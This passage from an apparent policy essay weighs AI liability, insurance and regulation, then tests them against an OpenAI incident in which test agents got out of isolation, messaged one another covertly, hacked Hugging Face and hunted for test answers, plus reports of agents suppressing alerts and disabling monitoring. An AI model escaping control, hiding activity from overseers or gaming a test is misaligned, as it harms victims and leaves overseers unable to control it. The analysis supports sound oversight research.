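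Compulsory insurance could also favour large companies. Trout reports that insurers charge technology companies 0.3 to 3 per cent of the limit for professional liability insurance. At those rates, $100 million of compulsory cover would cost between $300,000 and $3 million a year, and a new AI risk would probably cost more to insure. Trout warns that if the largest developers could use their own insurance subsidiaries, smaller competitors would have to find cover in a difficult market. He suggests that any requirement for smaller developers could rise with the scale of their activity.

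Having fewer companies does not always make an industry less safe. In Texas, the bond requirement mainly pushed out oil producers with worse environmental records. There is no comparable evidence that small AI developers are more dangerous. Curl and Rozenshtein note that with many developers, one may notice a problem that another has missed, and any single failure may do less damage. But more competitors can also increase the pressure to cut corners and give a regulator more companies to monitor.

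### When courts make mistakes

Courts can make a developer too cautious by holding it responsible for harm it did little to cause. The a16z guide describes an application that refuses to produce illegal content but can still fail when a user manipulates it repeatedly. To avoid lawsuits, its developer might make it refuse whole categories of question or limit users to fixed prompts, and honest users would lose a useful product because a few people misused it.

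Ball calls the outcomes of tort cases "casino dynamics" because a few claimants win very large awards while others get nothing. A developer cannot easily plan for such awards or buy insurance at a steady price. Insurance can even increase the awards. Trout cites research finding that courts in many places, including the United States, consider a defendant's insurance when they set damages.

Courts may also relax the rules on causation. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a power grid, but nobody can tell whether the attack would have failed without it. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often accept weaker evidence of causation if the defendant was clearly careless. In the 1998 case of *Zuchowicz*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if carelessness makes a kind of accident more likely, and one happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. A developer could therefore have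 to pay for damage from an attack that would have succeeded without its model. But this mainly threatens careless developers, because claimants must first provide strong evidence of fault.

Harms that developers never pay for can offset excessive awards. In the worked example, victims sue only half the time, so awards would have to average more than twice the actual harm before developers expected to pay for more harm than they caused. This offset does not help a safe developer that faces several bad judgments. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI to people who never pay for it, which is why Schwartzstein and Shleifer's error model supports reduced damages for some certified companies. A damages cap would make bad judgments less costly, but it would also limit good ones, and the developers that could cause the most harm would benefit most.

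### Incidents that developers prefer to hide

Liability can undermine regulation if, as Ramakrishnan warns, it discourages developers from investigating risks that regulators need to know about. In many other dangerous industries, regulators partly offset this incentive by pushing companies to test their products and report problems. Frontier AI has had much weaker testing and reporting rules.

The incentive can also affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the logs may show who used it in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights, victims will find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model. Publishing is the riskier choice, but it could reduce the developer's expected damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this problem worse, because under negligence a court could treat the decision to publish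 as careless.

Small regulatory penalties do little to make developers report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would increase a developer's expected damages by $30 million. Under SB 53, failing to report it would cost at most $1 million per violation. A developer that cared only about money would stay silent even if the state were certain to find out, unless hiding the incident also increased the damages. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for developers that fail to investigate, and these could also apply to developers that fail to disclose.

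Another option, proposed in the a16z guide, is to give developers that promptly report failures to a federal agency liability protection for the submission, as a federal law on cyber incidents does for companies. If the protection covered only the report, the hospitals could still sue and prove what happened from the developer's logs. Protecting the company from the lawsuit would be a much larger concession, and would give it less reason to fix the failures it disclosed. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes proposals that offer immunity in return for audits and disclosure, on the theory that companies will be more open if they don't fear lawsuits.

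Lawsuits can also bring out information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model before Google released a competitor. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Regulators can learn what questions to ask from such an allegation even if no court has accepted it. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls in a similar way.

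The disclosure problem is a drawback of adding liability to regulation, but a poor argument for relying on liability alone. Liability discourages voluntary investigation, which is partly why the legal duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan wants would be valuable.

### One layer as an excuse to drop the other

Each layer can also give politicians a reason to neglect the other. If insurers inspect AI developers, a government may decide it does not need its own inspectors. Trout calls this "a very warranted concern", because officials might never develop the expertise they need.

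Trout gives three reasons why private oversight can instead support public regulation. The threat of government intervention can make private oversight stricter. Insurers and governments can pool incident data and identify good practices. Insurers can also test a safety measure and then press the government to require it, as they did with airbags. He adds that the problem needs a separate paper.

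His first reason is the weakest, because the threat works only while the government has enough expertise to carry it out, and it may lose that expertise. The airbag example is more persuasive, but crash tests showed clearly whether an airbag worked. An insurer would find it much harder to show that a safeguard prevents engineered epidemics.

Insurers might also weaken liability, since they save money if courts and legislatures limit what their clients owe. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people push in the other direction, and cites a study that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence on the major American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. Compulsory AI insurance could still give insurers and developers a common interest they lacked in many of those disputes.

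Regulation can replace liability more directly, through a bargain. In Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests developers could accept a central regulator, perhaps modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, in return for firm limits on damages or complete protection from lawsuits. He thinks developers who defend the status quo take the greatest risk, because judges could extend liability to AI without any new law. He also believes liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

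If he is right about managers, giving up liability for catastrophes would reduce safety only a little. Giving it up for ordinary harms could reduce safety more, because a regulator focused on catastrophe may largely ignore a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. The bargain is most dangerous when the regulator overlooks a developer. In the badly sorted case, liability was worth $500 million per developer after legal costs, and immunity for developers below the threshold would have eliminated that benefit.

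In such a bargain, the immunity may outlast the safety rules. President Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement for large training runs 15 months after President Biden created it, but a statutory immunity would be much harder to undo. A legislature that wanted the bargain could make the immunity expire with the safety rules.

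## Three cases tested against both layers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. This real case is an easy test of both layers because OpenAI could pay, the victim was easy to identify and the known damage was small. The next two cases are invented, and each is harder than the one before. The same questions apply to all three: what a compute control would have done, whom the victims could sue, how much they could collect, what an insurer would have required, and who would bear the rest of the loss.

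### The attack on Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of what happened. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. A research model that it never intended to release, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of the trouble. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and separately, but they got onto the internet and left messages for one another on an internal service. They also searched other companies' computers for answers to the test, though the break-in did not raise their scores.

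Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were active during the week of the incident and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, though OpenAI says they also took company credentials.

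A compute threshold would probably have covered this model, since training at that scale almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP, and probably more than 10^26. But a duty to test before release would not have helped, because the testing caused the harm. The government would have needed a rule that applied from the start of training and covered the developer's own experiments.

Such a rule could have been a simple licence condition requiring OpenAI to run the same monitoring during internal tests as on its public products, even when the models were allowed to attempt dangerous tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on those products would have detected the incident. Training compute was only part of the danger, since OpenAI found that the agents responsible were mostly those it had allowed to reason for an exceptionally long time. Aguirre's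 cap on running speed would probably not have stopped them, because 1,200 agents should need far fewer chips than the 100,000 it allows.

Hugging Face had a strong negligence claim against OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI already had monitoring tools that would have caught the attack. A person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime, and Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from that alone.

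Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He said in a CNN interview, summarised in iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. OpenAI had not publicly agreed. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia can afford a lawsuit, but it sells chips to AI developers and may not want to sue one.

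Instead, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI, as Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It seeks a court order and legal costs but no damages, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, but a court may not accept that this gives it the right to sue. The anti-hacking claim may also depend on what OpenAI knew, since nobody there told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit", according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*.

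California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance and violates the unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court had ruled on the allegations as of mid-November.

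The penalties could be tiny. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the amount as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, or $5,000 for the two that California has named. The total depends on what the court counts:

| If each of these is one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
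| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action that Hugging Face reconstructed | 17,600 | $88 million |

California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices it challenges. That could be a larger sum, but the state would have to trace profits to a model that OpenAI never sold.

Court orders could matter more than money. LASST and California both want a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless an outside party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would be an ex ante control on every later experiment, although a judge would impose it on only one company, after an accident. OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out is a fair argument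 for a law that applies the same requirements to its competitors.

The lawsuits have also exposed a disagreement about disclosure. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with material that was already available. Most of these losses of control may have hurt nobody. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and it did let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at its offices. But OpenAI could choose whether to invite them. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that fifteen other states have asked OpenAI for information and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole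 industry. Mandatory incident reports would have given all these officials the same facts earlier.

An insurer could have missed the danger too. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often price AI policies by simulating a model's errors. This would not have revealed a flaw in how OpenAI ran its own tests. The insurer might also have used a questionnaire to ask whether OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents, but OpenAI believed that it did and could have answered yes.

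An inspector would have needed to check whether the isolation held and whether anyone who saw an agent escape could stop the test. California alleges that stopping a run was still a weakness on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent escaped during a training run, OpenAI detected it within minutes, and the run continued for another two hours. An insurer could require an automatic stop as a condition of cover and check that it works.

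Insurers might have disputed a claim. National Law Review notes that they may contest whether harm from an autonomous system was "expected or intended", which many policies exclude. An attack like this one also falls partly under each of cyber, product liability and professional liability insurance. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives over a safety issue that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a reason to discourage the kind of warning that OpenAI's managers needed in May.

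Hugging Face must bear its own costs unless OpenAI pays them privately. The larger gap is that nobody has asked a court to make OpenAI pay for the disaster that might have happened. Weil's near-miss damages would cover that risk, but they are added to ordinary damages, and neither LASST nor California is claiming damages.

### A $60 billion attack with an open model

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to become as capable as those in the July incident. Suppose a small developer trains such a model with 5×10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and publishes the weights. A criminal downloads them and uses the model to cause $60 billion of damage. The developer has $2 billion of assets and $50 million of insurance.

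No compute control applies. The developer had no duty to test the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The criminal has no money, so the victims sue the developer. Even if they win, they can collect at most $2.05 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the loss. The victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the other $57.95 billion.

Some further assumptions help show which changes in the law would matter. Publishing the model carries a 1 per cent chance of the attack, so the expected harm is $600 million. The developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and block the misuse, which would remove the risk but cost $80 million in lost business. Under existing law, victims have a 10 per cent chance of winning, because they may be unable to identify the model and a court may decide that the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation. Insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay.

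| Change to the law | Chance that victims win | Most they can collect | Developer's expected cost of publishing | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $2.05bn (3.4%) | $2m | Yes |
| Victims always win | 100% | $2.05bn (3.4%) | $20.5m | Yes |
| $2bn of compulsory cover | 10% | $4bn (6.7%) | $4m | Yes |
| $2bn of cover, and victims always win | 100% | $4bn (6.7%) | $40m | Yes |
| $20bn of compulsory cover | 10% | $22bn (36.7%) | $22m | Yes |
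| $20bn of cover, and victims always win | 100% | $22bn (36.7%) | $220m | No |

A more generous causation rule achieves very little on its own. It raises the developer's cost of publishing tenfold, to $20.5 million, but that is still far less than $80 million, and victims can collect no more than before. Combined with $20 billion of cover, the rule is enough to make the developer keep the model private if victims win at least about 36 per cent of the time. That rate is still hard to reach, because no causation rule can help victims who don't know which model the criminal used.

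The $20 billion requirement, which matches Trout's upper estimate of private capacity, is also unrealistic. At the rates he reports for catastrophe cover, the premium would be $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. That could use up all the developer's assets, so the mandate would in practice be a ban.

A smaller policy could work if the insurer refused to cover developers that publish models like this one. The developer would have to keep the model private to get cover, regardless of the incentives implied by the table. This condition would protect the public far better than the $2 billion of cover itself. But insurers would be deciding which open models may exist, and they have no reason to consider the benefits to researchers and small businesses, who pay them nothing.

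All the insurance rows assume that the mandate covers this developer. If the mandate applies only above a compute threshold, the first row describes what happens. To cover this developer, legislators would have to base the mandate on something other than compute, such as what the model can do or the data used to train it.

They could also lower the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP. If developers above the threshold only had to report the training run, nothing in the table would change. If they also had to test their models, and regulators could stop publication, the rule could reduce the harm. With tests that had a 60 per cent chance of detecting this model's dangerous ability, the chance of the attack would fall from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent and the expected harm from $600 million to $240 million. At $200,000 per model, the $360 million saved would pay for 1,800 tests, so the rule would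 be worth its testing costs if at least one covered model in 1,800 was this dangerous.

This advantage would last only about 18 months if efficiency triples each year, because an equivalent model would then fall below the new threshold. The rule would also miss foreign developers outside the regulator's reach.

Victims could recover more from a richer defendant. If the criminal had rented computers from a large cloud provider, and a court held the provider jointly and severally liable, the provider might have to pay the full $60 billion. Victims would then receive far more than in any row of the table. But the provider may have had no way of knowing what an ordinary customer was doing, and a criminal with suitable hardware would not need a provider. Providers might also respond by refusing small customers, as the plastics suppliers did with implant makers.

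### A loss that nobody can pay for

In the last row of the table, the developer's expected cost of publishing would still be $220 million if the attack caused $60 trillion of damage or an engineered pathogen killed most of humanity. The insurer might still demand good precautions, but it would be protecting its own $20 billion. After such a disaster, there might be no functioning court to hear a claim, and money could not replace what people had lost.

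Only a measure that changes the developer's conduct beforehand can help. A prior control can stop the system from being built or released, and the threat of a penalty for near misses can make the developer fix the underlying fault. Both work only if someone recognises the danger in time.

A cap on training compute is also subject to this requirement. It stops every run above a certain size, so no one has to identify the dangerous ones, but legislators must know roughly where the danger begins to choose that size. The model in the second case was far below any cap now under discussion. A test before release needs evaluators who know what to look for. A near-miss penalty needs someone to notice a small harm and understand that the same fault could cause a much larger one. As Weil acknowledges, such a penalty cannot work for systems that are unlikely to give any warning.

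The Hugging Face attack suggests that people are slow to recognise such warnings. OpenAI dates the agents' first message to 12 May and their first unintended internet access to 26 May. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The agents' activity was not especially well hidden, since they caused an outage and interfered with one another's work.

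After the attack, OpenAI knew which behaviour to search for and improved its monitoring tools. It then found that unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Future warnings may be harder to see. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's statement that OpenAI had discovered agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

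Two layers that depend on the same warning signs can fail together. Suppose 100 systems would each cause an irrecoverable disaster. Tests would catch 70 of them, and the threat of near-miss penalties would lead developers to fix 50. If the two measures worked independently, 15 dangerous systems would get past both. But if the 30 that tests miss never misbehave where anyone can see it, the 50 that developers fix would all be among the 70 that tests catch. The penalties would then stop no additional systems, and 30 would get past both layers.

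The second layer is more useful if it includes people who can see things that those in the first layer cannot. Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems three days before OpenAI's security alert on 19 July. An inspector who read only the developer's test results would not have had that information. Employees, cloud providers and insurers may each notice different signs, but these help only if somebody collects their reports and has the power to stop a test.

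There may be few more chances to learn from smaller accidents. One of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning shot "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and OpenAI's later incidents suggest that at least minor warnings will continue. But if the investigator is right about serious ones, the best opportunity to use a penalty that depends on the victim's willingness to pursue it has already passed.

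A legislature could let an attorney general seek near-miss penalties without waiting for a victim to sue. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the award had to be $10 billion. The highest possible penalty in the California table, $88 million, is less than 1 per cent of that.

To penalise a near miss that could have led to human extinction, the legislature would have to choose a figure for the loss, and a very large figure would produce a penalty that no developer could pay. The government could still revoke the developer's licence or cut off its access to chips, if officials understood the near miss soon enough to act.
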